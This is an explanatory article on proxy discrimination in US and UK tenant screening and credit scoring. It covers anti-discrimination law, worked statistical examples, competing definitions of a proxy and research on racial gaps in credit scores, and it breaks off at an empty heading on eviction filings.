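# Proxy discrimination in the screening of housing and credit applicants

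## How applicants are screened and what the law forbids

Proxy discrimination happens when someone choosing between people relies on a fact that partly substitutes for a forbidden one. Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the United Kingdom bars landlords and lenders from turning applicants away because of race, sex, disability and certain other protected traits. Screening systems seldom take those traits as inputs. They use signals, which are pieces of information about the applicant such as a credit score, an eviction filing, a criminal record or the source of an income. A signal may help predict whether someone will pay. But groups also differ, often for reasons that long predate the application, in how many of their members have a low score or a court record, so a rule that never mentions race can still reject Black applicants more often than white ones. Such a signal is a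 proxy, though lawyers and statisticians disagree about exactly what counts as one.

Software now does much of this screening, and applicants rarely see it happen. The law distinguishes sharply between rules adopted to exclude a group and rules that merely have that effect. In 2025 and 2026, US federal agencies moved to stop policing the second kind.

### A rental application in the United States

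An imaginary renter has a credit score of 640, one past eviction case, which she won, and a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays a large part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord). She fills in a form and pays a fee, and the landlord passes her details to a tenant-screening company. In its guidance on these companies, the US housing department (HUD, 2024) counted hundreds of them, which together earn about a billion dollars a year. Most landlords, large and small, now use their reports, according to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) findings reported by Money.

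The company's software matches what an applicant typed against credit files, court records and datasets bought from courts or data brokers. HUD noted that some of those datasets are never updated after purchase, so a case dismissed last year may still appear open. The software can also attach a stranger's record to the applicant, typically when the record holds only a name or an initial. HUD wrote that this mistake is more common with surnames prevalent among Hispanic, Asian or Black people. Two groups with identical histories can therefore have different files before the company applies any rule or score.

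Before computing any score, the software applies knock-out rules, each of which automatically rejects an applicant over a single fact. If the landlord has chosen "no eviction filings", our renter is rejected, because the court records in these reports tend to include eviction cases regardless of the outcome. The landlord may never learn that she won her case. Some reports list the records found, while others show only whether the applicant "passed" or "failed" in each area.

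If she gets past the filters, the company may score her. *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023), from the credit-reporting industry's US trade association, CDIA, lists the industry's outputs as lease-risk scores, credit scores, scores weighted to the client's wishes, and a recommendation that results from applying the client's criteria. HUD found that the landlord, the company or both may set the criteria and the pass mark, and that the company decides what the defaults are and how far a client can change them, so CDIA's description of the criteria as the client's is only partly right. A landlord who keeps the default, rather than choosing a requirement such as a credit score above 700, has more or less adopted the company's choice.

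Developers can also use machine learning to choose screening criteria. They give a model the records of people who were and were not evicted, and the variables it finds to be associated with eviction become the criteria. It is unclear how many companies do this, because they advertise artificial intelligence but disclose little about what it does. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says only that "some tools" make such predictions, and its auditors interviewed just three screening companies.

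The decision formally belongs to the landlord, who can override the recommendation. HUD advised landlords to check for themselves whether the facts in a report really disqualify an applicant, to ignore eviction cases that the tenant won, and to waive a minimum-income rule where someone else will pay the rent. All three would help our renter. But the advice was never binding, and by February 2025 HUD had removed the document from its website. In March, HUD told GAO that it was reviewing its guidance to fit an executive order, that it was updating the site, and that the guidance still applied. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) does not list the document as withdrawn.

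If a landlord rejects an applicant because of a screening report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to tell her so. The CFPB warned that renters who don't get this notice may not know that a report exists and so cannot correct it. GAO counted about 26,700 complaints to the bureau about screening between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because renters who never got a notice may not have known to complain, and renters with accurate reports had little reason to.

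### Referencing in England

In England, tenant screening is called tenant referencing. Wallace, Burrows and colleagues interviewed 122 people about digital risk profiling in the housing market, 50 of them about private renting. Referencing firms use electronic payslips, tax and company records, fraud checks and credit files. Increasingly they also use Open Banking, which lets them read a tenant's bank transactions with the tenant's permission. They lack good data on how tenants behaved with previous landlords and how secure their jobs are. Wallace and colleagues say this is why English firms have not automated referencing as fully as American and Australian ones, and why many combine software with human judgement.

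Landlords in the study often overrode the firm's recommendation because they accepted the tenant's explanation of a weak profile or simply liked the tenant. The researchers think full automation would shut more people out. That seems plausible, but landlords and agents also use this discretion earlier, when it is harder to see. Many turned people away on "soft attributes" before any formal referencing began, and interviews cannot show how many people were rejected at that stage or who they were. A landlord's preference for one tenant over another is also a screening signal, but unlike a credit score it leaves no record.

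The tools worked poorly for young people and migrants with little credit history, people with bad credit, and people with irregular work. Applicants often received a conditional offer that required a guarantor or rent in advance, which not every tenant could provide. American landlords do something similar when they accept an applicant with an extra fee. A count of acceptances and refusals does not capture these conditions. Lenders share data on borrowers' outcomes, so they can test credit scores against them. Wallace and colleagues found no such exchange in private renting, so English referencing lacks this check.

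### A loan application

Suppose the renter later applies for a US mortgage. The lender runs her income, debts and credit report through an automated underwriting system, which estimates how likely she is to repay. The dominant systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. According to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), the systems show whether the loan would qualify for sale to either company, and the lender still decides whether to make it. Lenders that are not banks sell most of their loans to these two companies, though, so making a loan that neither will buy can be expensive for them, just as ignoring a screening recommendation can be for a landlord.

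As of September 2025, neither company's system used AI to decide eligibility, although both used some inputs produced by machine learning. Freddie Mac's representatives told GAO that adding alternative credit variables in 2023 had raised acceptance rates, particularly for Black borrowers. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that using more data does not always exclude more applicants. Lenders outside the mortgage market may use a wider range of data. The online lender Upstart used educational data in its model, and several senators objected that this could discriminate against minorities (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, 2022).

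A refused borrower has a stronger right to an explanation than a refused renter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give specific reasons, either automatically or on request. Some researchers and consumer advocates told GAO that complex models make this hard, because the lender may not know which inputs led to the refusal.

Public bodies also screen people, but usually to place them in a queue. Local authorities in England rank applicants for social housing, and local agencies in the US ration vouchers, public housing and supportive housing (homes that come with care or other services). These schemes mostly assess need, so a fact that counts against an applicant with a private landlord, such as a period of homelessness, may move them up the list.

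### What US law forbids

The two most important federal statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes and protects seven traits: race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status (having or expecting children). ECOA covers credit of every kind. It does not protect disability or familial status, but it adds marital status, age and income from public assistance. Both statutes apply to mortgages. A lender who marks an applicant down for living on benefits is using a trait that ECOA protects. The Fair Housing Act does not protect benefit income, so an applicant marked down by a landlord for the same reason has to argue that it is a proxy for race or disability, unless state or local law protects source of income, as it does in some places.

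Both statutes forbid disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Plaintiffs rarely find a written admission of intent, so courts let them prove it from circumstances, such as exceptions that a landlord makes only for white applicants. HUD's 2024 guidance also treated screening by proxy as disparate treatment. A landlord who adopts a sweeping criminal-records rule to keep down the number of Black tenants is discriminating intentionally, even if the rule admits some Black applicants and excludes some white ones.

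Disparate impact, or the effects test, needs no intent. It concerns a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. Under the version in HUD's guidance, the argument passes back and forth:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, a disparity between groups, or that it reinforces segregation. National, state or local statistics can serve as proof.
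2. The defendant then has to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. A speculative interest will not do.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller disparity. This is the less discriminatory alternative, or LDA.

Our renter might show that rejecting everyone with an eviction filing excludes a larger share of Black applicants than of others. The landlord would answer that he needs tenants who pay. She would then propose counting only recent cases that the tenant lost, and the outcome would probably depend on whether that narrower rule predicts unpaid rent about as well as the original one.

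The usual measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a landlord approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. A rule of thumb in employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the Supreme Court has never settled how to measure disparity in credit. The ratio can mislead when nearly everyone is approved. A lender that approves 95% of Black applicants and 99% of white applicants has a ratio of 0.96, well above 0.8, yet it rejects Black applicants five times as often.

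The raw ratio also doesn't account for differences between applicants. Kumar and colleagues note that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, and that federal agencies preferred statistics that control for creditworthiness. The result therefore depends on which controls are used. Controlling for credit score, for example, removes any disparity that the score itself produces. Kumar and colleagues wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on a disparate-impact theory, partly because regulators interpreted business necessity broadly.

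The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a suit against the Texas housing department. Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), a law-firm briefing, recounts that the Court attached "safeguards" against "abusive" suits. The main one is that a plaintiff must identify the policy that causes a statistical gap, because the gap alone does not make a case. In January HUD (2026) proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulation, and in August the deletion was still a proposal (HUD, 2026). The 2015 decision stands whether or not HUD deletes the regulation, and private plaintiffs can sue on it.

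The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact claims in credit. Lower federal courts have allowed such claims under ECOA since the 1980s, but the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's briefing *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

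### What UK law forbids

In Great Britain a single statute, the Equality Act 2010, covers both letting and lending. *Rental discrimination*, a guide from the English housing charity Shelter, lists the traits protected in letting: disability, race, religion or belief, pregnancy or maternity, sex, gender reassignment and sexual orientation. The Act protects age, marriage and civil partnership in other settings, but not when someone rents out a home. An English landlord can therefore turn down renters for being young. *Preventing rental discrimination* (2025), from the National Residential Landlords Association, gives the example of a retirement home.

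Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait, including one the landlord wrongly believes the person has. The law excuses it only in extremely limited circumstances. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral policy that puts people who share such a trait at a particular disadvantage. The landlord has a defence if the policy is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which generally requires that it be rationally connected to the aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it.

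In the UK, a landlord defending a policy has to show that it was no harsher than it needed to be. The American search for a less discriminatory alternative covers much the same ground, but in the US the plaintiff has to prove that such an alternative exists. This difference in the burden of proof could decide a case.

Blanket bans on tenants who receive benefits show how the indirect test works. Income is not a protected trait, but women and disabled people are more likely to claim benefits, and county courts tended to find such bans indirectly discriminatory for that reason. Those rulings did not bind other courts, but since May 1, 2026 the Renters' Rights Act has prohibited landlords from refusing people because they claim benefits or have children. A landlord who knows that an applicant is disabled also may not, without the same justification, treat them badly because of something that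 results from the disability. Arrears run up during an illness might qualify, and the applicant would not need statistics about groups to make the claim.

| Idea | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a rental applicant | Tenant screening | Tenant referencing |
| Main statutes | Fair Housing Act 1968; Equal Credit Opportunity Act 1974 | Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) |
| Worse treatment because of a protected trait | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
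| Neutral rule that falls harder on a group | Disparate impact, or the effects test (accepted for housing in 2015; unsettled for credit) | Indirect discrimination |
| Defendant's justification | Necessary to a substantial, legitimate, non-discriminatory interest; in credit, business necessity | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| Gentler ways to reach the same aim | Less discriminatory alternative, which the plaintiff must prove | Part of proportionality, which the defendant must show |
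| Marital status | Protected in credit, not in the Fair Housing Act | Not protected in letting |
| Income from benefits | Protected in credit, not in the Fair Housing Act | Not an Equality Act trait; separate ban in private renting since May 2026 |

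## How a neutral signal comes to stand for a protected trait

A hypothetical lender reviews 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Group membership is a protected trait, so the lender's files leave it out. In group A, 5% of borrowers missed payments, and in group B, 10% did. Each group's rate is the same in every postcode, so an address doesn't help predict missed payments once the borrower's group is known. But one flagged postcode holds 20% of group A and 70% of group B.

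| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode | 10 misses among 200 | 70 misses among 700 | 80 misses among 900 (8.9%) |
| Elsewhere | 40 misses among 800 | 30 misses among 300 | 70 misses among 1,100 (6.4%) |

A model fitted to the lender's files can use only the last column, where people in the flagged postcode miss payments 2.5 percentage points more often than everyone else, so it predicts a higher rate for anyone who lives there. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted rate above 8%, it refuses everyone in the postcode, which means 70% of B and 20% of A. These refusals don't follow risk, because the lender turns away 200 members of A who miss payments 5% of the time and accepts 300 members of B who miss them 10% of the time.

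### An omitted cause

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, discussed zip codes and credit scores as signals that raise the problem, because both correlate with traits that the law keeps out of the model. When a model lacks the group, the weight b that it gives the postcode is

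b = β + γ × δ

Here β is the effect of postcode among people in the same group, γ is the effect of group among people in the same postcode, and δ is B's share of the flagged postcode minus its share of everywhere else. In the example, β is zero, γ is 5 percentage points, and δ is 700/900 − 300/1,100, or about 0.505. The entire penalty is therefore 0.05 × 0.505, or about 2.5 percentage points. It would vanish if the groups paid equally well or were spread evenly across postcodes, but neither is likely in a segregated city with unequal incomes.

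Suppose B misses more payments because fewer of its members have savings. Applicants with savings miss payments 4% of the time and applicants without them 14%, whatever their group, and 10% of A and 60% of B have no savings. These figures give the overall rates of 5% for A and 10% for B. Once the lender adds savings to the model, neither group nor postcode improves its predictions. Approvals would still be unequal, since a lender that refused everyone without savings would refuse 60% of B and 10% of A, but the refusals would be based on savings rather than on where applicants live.

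In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Prince and Schwarcz call this kind of proxy "indirect" and expect it to become rarer as firms collect more data. They are more pessimistic about cases where nobody can measure the real cause. Car insurers, for example, have long found that girls drive more carefully than boys, but care is hard to observe, so a model without sex in it will tend to use whatever data correlates with sex. Insurers that record sudden braking have less need for such proxies. The hardest case is a trait that causes the outcome, such as the gene for Huntington's disease, because no amount of other data makes it irrelevant. An insurer's model without the genetic test could still use visits to a support group's website as a proxy.

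In credit, a signal probably serves both as a proxy for a protected trait and as a predictor of individual risk, and more data can strengthen both uses. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), written for the UK's financial regulator, cites US research by Fuster and others which found that more complex credit models disadvantaged minority borrowers, partly by inferring race and partly by predicting individual risk more accurately.

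### Rival definitions of a proxy

Most people would call the flagged postcode a proxy, but they would give different reasons, and small changes to the story divide them.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses the loosest definition of a proxy, which is any signal that correlates with a protected trait. The computer scientist Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions in circulation and found this one far too easy to satisfy, since almost any two interesting facts about people correlate a little. The correlation also depends on the population, so a signal might correlate with race across the US, not in Georgia, and then strongly in Atlanta. Tschantz's best counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a substitute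 for race.

One response is to demand a strong correlation. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, finds the value of a signal at which a group is most concentrated, then divides the share of members who have that value by the share of non-members who do. For B and the flagged postcode, the ratio is 70% divided by 20%, or 3.5. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, prefers this ratio to requiring that a fixed share of the people with some value belong to the group, because a fixed share is stricter for small groups. A 95% share means a ratio of 19 when the group makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 when it makes up 3%. The firm still has to choose a minimum ratio. Sharma suggests using signals that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as a guide, which is practical but ties the standard to what lenders do now.

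Prince and Schwarcz define a neutral practice as proxy discrimination when it disproportionately harms a protected group and its usefulness comes at least partly from that disproportionate harm. A signal is an unintentional proxy if it stops predicting the outcome once the model controls for the protected trait. Their example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer knew people's genes, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. But it isn't a proxy for race, even though Black customers would pay more, because it would probably still predict claims after the insurer controlled for race.

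The flagged postcode is a proxy on this test because its penalty falls from 2.5 points to zero when the model includes group. The result would be different if the main employer in the postcode had closed and 10% of the people there now missed payments, whichever group they belonged to, against 5% elsewhere. The lender would refuse the same people as before, and the postcode would correlate with group just as strongly. But Prince and Schwarcz would no longer call it proxy discrimination, because the address would now predict missed payments within each group. It would be ordinary disparate impact, which the lender might be able to justify.

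Real postcodes are likely to combine the two explanations, so the exact wording of the definition matters. The Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma reports it, requires that a signal predict the outcome only through its association with the group. A postcode that owed half its predictive power to local job losses would not be a proxy under that definition, but it would be under Prince and Schwarcz's.

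*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) counts a step in a model's calculation as proxy use if the step's result is closely associated with the trait and also influences the decision. The trait must predict the result and the result must predict the trait. Without that two-way requirement, almost every model would count as using a proxy, because someone with enough inputs can usually work out anyone's race or sex. A bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black postcode is therefore using postcodes, but not as a proxy for race. The definition also applies to a bank that refuses mostly Black postcodes but hides it by offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them. The overall approval rates look equal, but anyone who can read the code can still find the step that separates Black from white applicants.

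Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), and the flagged postcode scores about 0.11. Influence is the chance that swapping in another random applicant's postcode would change the decision, which here is about 50%. Analysts choose the thresholds, so they would find proxy use here with an association threshold of 0.1 but not with one of 0.2. Neither figure takes missed payments into account, so both stay the same when the employer closes. Datta and colleagues leave that difference to a human judge, who decides whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable.

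*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a stricter definition for single decisions. An explanation of a decision counts as proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention a protected trait but every real person it fits has the same one. "Lives in the flagged postcode" fits 200 members of A as well as people outside A, so it wouldn't count.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as something that the trait helps to cause, directly or through other steps, and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. The flagged postcode could qualify if landlords elsewhere refused to let to members of B, because group membership then affected where people lived. It would not qualify if the trait were disability and a polluting factory in the postcode had made people ill, because the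 address then affected the trait. The 2,000 borrower records could be identical in both cases, so an analyst has to assume a causal story before applying the definition, and a lender's critics may well assume a different one from the lender's.

Once the analyst has chosen a proxy, Kilbertus and colleagues say that a model discriminates if directly changing the proxy, and letting everything it affects adjust, would change the predictions. The flagged postcode fails this test under either causal story, so only its label is in doubt. They prefer to intervene on the proxy because nobody can run an experiment that changes a person's race, while changing the address or name on a form is easy. Tschantz objects that a useful proxy need not be an effect of the trait. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills might prefer people who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health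 makes people both more willing to do that work and less likely to have high bills, but neither of these causes the other.

The remaining definition is based on motive and treats a proxy as a pretext, a neutral criterion that someone adopts in order to reach a protected group. Redlining is the classic case. Prince and Schwarcz recount that after mid-twentieth-century laws barred US banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them refused to serve mostly Black areas instead, and studies found that the practice did not reflect the areas' real riskiness. A pretext doesn't even require a real correlation between the criterion and the protected trait. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the US Supreme Court wrote that pension status may be a proxy for age where an employer supposes that the two are correlated and acts on that belief.

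US federal agencies have moved towards this definition. Under Justice Department guidance dated July 29, 2025, race-neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation adopts them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage a protected group, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The 2026 federal credit rules cover neutral criteria only when they are proxies "designed or applied" with that kind of intention, in the wording reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Under that wording, a lender who picked the flagged postcode to keep B out has used a proxy, but a lender whose software settled on the same postcode has not, even though both refuse the same 900 people.

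*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls deliberate proxy discrimination "masking", and suggests that the accidental kind probably happens more often. A lender who never checks why a postcode predicts missed payments benefits from not knowing, since there is no bad motive for anyone to discover. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whom Tschantz discusses, were uneasy about this because they thought that continuing to use a method after learning why it works looks much like choosing it for that reason. Prince and Schwarcz similarly leave room to treat discrimination as intentional when a firm knows what its software is doing and keeps using it.

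Tschantz sorts these ideas into seven relationships between the signal, the trait and the decision. They include whether the signal can predict the trait, whether the model uses the signal, and whether it does so because it lacks the trait. All seven hold for the flagged postcode as first described. After the employer closes, two fail, because the model would now use the postcode even if it had data on group membership and even if the groups lived side by side. He concludes that no single definition is correct, and that the label "proxy" fits better as more of the relationships hold and as they get stronger. He thinks a law that banned proxies as such would have to define them artificially narrowly, or it would forbid nearly all classification.

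That seems right as a description of how people use the word. But the question Prince and Schwarcz ask is the most useful one for judging a screening rule, because the answer changes when the facts about risk change. To answer it, someone has to know each applicant's group.

### When the records themselves differ

In the cases so far, the records were accurate and the groups did miss payments at different rates. A signal can harm one group more than another even when the records are wrong or the groups miss payments at the same rate.

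A neutral signal can come to stand for a protected trait when records are less accurate for one group, as with the surname mismatches that HUD described. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have been evicted, and that the software wrongly adds an eviction to the reports of 1% of the others in A and 5% of the others in B. Then 109 applicants in A and 145 in B have an eviction on their reports. A landlord who rejects all of them rejects 9 applicants from A and 45 from B who were never evicted. An eviction on a report is also weaker evidence about an applicant from B, because it is correct only 69% of the time, compared with 92% for A.

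Prince and Schwarcz would not count this as proxy discrimination, because the false records only make the signal less useful to the landlord. The remedy is also different, since better matching would help both the landlord and the applicants.

Missing records cause similar harm, but less visibly. When an applicant's credit file is nearly empty, a well-designed model predicts something close to the average for people with thin files, so it can't distinguish a reliable payer who recently arrived in the country from an unreliable one. Its predictions may be right on average for the group but wrong for most of the people in it.

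Accurate records can mislead when police, courts or landlords produce them unevenly. Arrest records and eviction filings show actions taken by police and landlords. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article on automated tenant screening, argues that credit, eviction and criminal records come from institutions that helped create racial inequality in housing and wealth, and that screening software therefore repeats that inequality.

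Suppose 20% of tenants in each of two groups, A and B, fall behind on rent at some point. B's landlords take half of those tenants to court, and A's landlords take a quarter. Then 10% of B and 5% of A have a court filing, so a rule against filings excludes twice the share of B even though both groups fell behind at the same rate. Among tenants with no filing, about 16% of A and 11% of B have been behind on rent, so a landlord who treats clean records alike slightly favors A.

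Correcting errors in eviction records wouldn't solve this problem, because every filing really happened. The problem gets worse if a developer trains a model to predict eviction filings. The model then learns whom landlords take to court, so a higher risk score partly reflects having had stricter landlords. The model would still appear accurate when checked against the same court data.

Past discrimination can also create real differences in risk. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues point to historical redlining by landlords in the UK, which could have left lasting differences in the riskiness of the areas where members of minority ethnic groups tend to live. A postcode with that history may accurately predict losses within each group. Whether a lender should be allowed to use it is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by testing its accuracy.

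The last mechanism is a mismatch between what a landlord wants to know, which is whether someone will pay the rent, and what a credit score mostly reflects, which is how people have handled other debts. *A Home for Digital Equity* describes two Black women whose rental applications failed in Massachusetts in 2021 after a screening company gave them low scores. Both blamed debts unrelated to renting, and they had 16 and 26 years of good rental history. These are the applicants' own accounts, from a lawsuit, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. If two groups pay rent equally reliably but one carries more medical or student debt, a score can be accurate about debts and still penalise that group for something the landlord doesn't care about. A housing voucher widens the mismatch, because a public body pays much of the rent.

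Exposing this mistake would require comparing the score with tenants' rent payments rather than with loan defaults. English referencing firms lack the shared data to do that.

### Why deleting the trait does not solve the problem

In the postcode example, removing group from the model creates the postcode penalty. The postcode has no weight in a model that includes group, but 2.5 points in a model that leaves it out. Using group openly would still be worse for B. With the same 8% limit, the lender would refuse every member of B instead of 70%, and accept every member of A, which is disparate treatment. Without group, the lender accepts the 300 members of B who live outside the postcode, but still refuses the other 700, along with the 200 members of A who live there.

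Deleting the postcode as well may not be enough, because other data can contain the same information about the trait. Lawyers and computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system predicts default from postcodes even though its training data leave out skin colour. It draws on the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argued that withholding every such signal often means losing information that is relevant to the decision. One signal can also affect another. Living in the flagged postcode might raise someone's car-insurance premium, which then appears in the bank statements the lender reads. Kilbertus and colleagues show that leaving a proxy out is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any of the remaining inputs.

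Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose three facts about an applicant are each 3.5 times as common in B as in A, like the flagged postcode, and are unrelated to one another within each group. Someone with one of them has a 78% chance of belonging to B, which rises to 92% with two and about 98% with all three. A reviewer who checked each signal separately against Sharma's ratio, with a cut-off of 19, would pass all three, although their combined ratio is about 43. Sometimes a signal is informative only in combination with another. Tschantz's example is the language someone speaks at home, which is a much better guide to whether they are an immigrant once you know which country they live in.

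If a protected trait would improve a model's predictions but is left out of the data, variables that track the trait will also reduce the model's errors. Prince and Schwarcz describe this as software "seeking out" proxies, though the model has no aim of learning an applicant's race. A larger file on each applicant contains more possible proxies. Pope and Sydnor proposed refitting the model to separate a variable's own predictive value from its value as a proxy. This may work better than deleting variables, but it requires data on the trait.

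The claim that proxy discrimination is inevitable applies only when the trait predicts the outcome in a way that the other available data can't capture more directly. If income, savings and past rent payments already account for the difference between A and B, the postcode no longer improves the prediction by standing in for group, and deleting group does no harm of this kind. Whether they do depends on the signal, the market and the quality of the records.

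## What records of real applicants show

Whether a signal acts as a proxy depends on how much more common it is in some groups than others, how often it is wrong, and how well it predicts unpaid rent or debt. Researchers have measured the differences between groups much better than they have measured how well signals predict nonpayment. Landlords and lenders learn whether an applicant pays only if they accept them, so usually nobody finds out whether the people a filter turned away would have paid.

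### Credit scores

Credit files don't record race, so many earlier studies guessed it from the racial mix of a person's neighbourhood. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) instead linked credit records to census answers and federal tax returns for more than 25 million Americans. They used VantageScore 4.0, a common US credit score.

| | Average score, 2020 | Had a bill or debt 90+ days overdue by age 30 | Fell behind in the four years after scoring 650 |
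|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | about 52% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |

The Hispanic figure in the last column comes from the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an account of the same research, which puts the rate about 5 points above the White rate. A landlord who wanted a score above 700 would accept someone with the average White score and refuse someone with the average Black or Hispanic score. Family income doesn't explain these differences. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as White people whose parents were at the 25th. The gap between Black and White people is 95 points at age 25 and still 92 points at age 60.

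About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, so the racial gap in credit scores mostly reflects what is in the files. The most common serious delinquencies are phone, TV, electricity and gas bills sent to debt collectors, followed by medical bills. Student loans, credit cards, car loans and mortgages account for far fewer. An unpaid gas bill probably predicts unpaid rent better than an unpaid hospital bill does, but a landlord who sees only the score can't tell which kind of bill lowered it.

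In the previous section, adding savings to a lender's model removed the postcode penalty, but real data on income and wealth explain much less. Bakker and colleagues found that each additional percentile of income was associated with a delinquency rate about 0.35 percentage points lower. Black people are about 16 percentiles lower on average, so income accounts for roughly 5.5 points, or 15%, of the 37-point gap in delinquency rates between Black and White people. Income and wealth together explain at most 10–35% of the gaps by race, class and hometown. A lender that left out race but knew everyone's income and wealth would still lack most of the explanation, and any input that tracked race could supply some of the rest. A parent's credit score alone accounts for about a third of the gaps, which suggests how well family background could stand in for race if a lender had data on it.

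People with the same score don't repay equally reliably if they belong to different groups, as the last column of the table shows. At a score of 650, Black borrowers repay somewhat less reliably on average than White borrowers. VantageScore's own 2022 study found no such bias, but it inferred race from zip codes. Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis and traced most of the disagreement to the use of zip codes.

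It doesn't follow that scores favour Black applicants. Bakker and colleagues also compared people who went on to behave alike, and found that Black people still had lower scores beforehand. Both results can hold at once. Suppose a score sorts people only into high and low:

| | High score | Low score | Reliable payers with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 White applicants | 80, of whom 16 miss payments | 20, of whom 12 miss payments | 8 of 72 (11%) |
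| 100 Black applicants | 40, of whom 12 miss payments | 60, of whom 42 miss payments | 18 of 46 (39%) |

Among applicants with similar scores, Black applicants miss payments more often than White applicants, so a lender could say that the score, if anything, favors Black applicants. But among applicants who would have paid, Black applicants are about 3.5 times as likely as White applicants to get a low score. Lenders can cite the first statistic because they care mainly about how people with a given score behave, and rejected applicants can cite the second because they care about whether people like them get a fair score.

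Scores also predict default less accurately for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used a panel of credit reports covering 50 million people. A rejected mortgage applicant has no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity credit in the two years after applying. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

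These estimates rely on race inferred from names and addresses. Blattner and Nelson also counted mortgage applicants as rejected if they had no new mortgage within three quarters, which would include people who changed their minds. But a separate statistical model of mortgage lending gave similar gaps of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants.

Credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants, but the legal ban on using race in them seems to explain little of the gap. Blattner and Nelson tried training separate models for each group and giving minority borrowers more weight in a shared model, and neither closed much of it. The contents of the files mattered more. Minority and low-income applicants tend to have fewer loans, shorter histories, more past defaults or only one type of credit, and these differences explain about half of the gap. These results are about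 accuracy, so they don't rule out proxies. A model can rank people about as well with race as without it and still put quite different weights on postcode or income, and a proxy would show up in those weights.

These studies are also less informative about renters because they measure debts, not rent. TransUnion SmartMove, a screening service from one of the big credit bureaus, tells landlords that traditional credit scores were not created to predict whether a tenant will pay. It sells a rental score instead, which it advertises as 15% better than a traditional score at predicting eviction. That is a vendor's claim, and a relative gain means little without knowing how accurate the traditional score was.

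### Eviction filings

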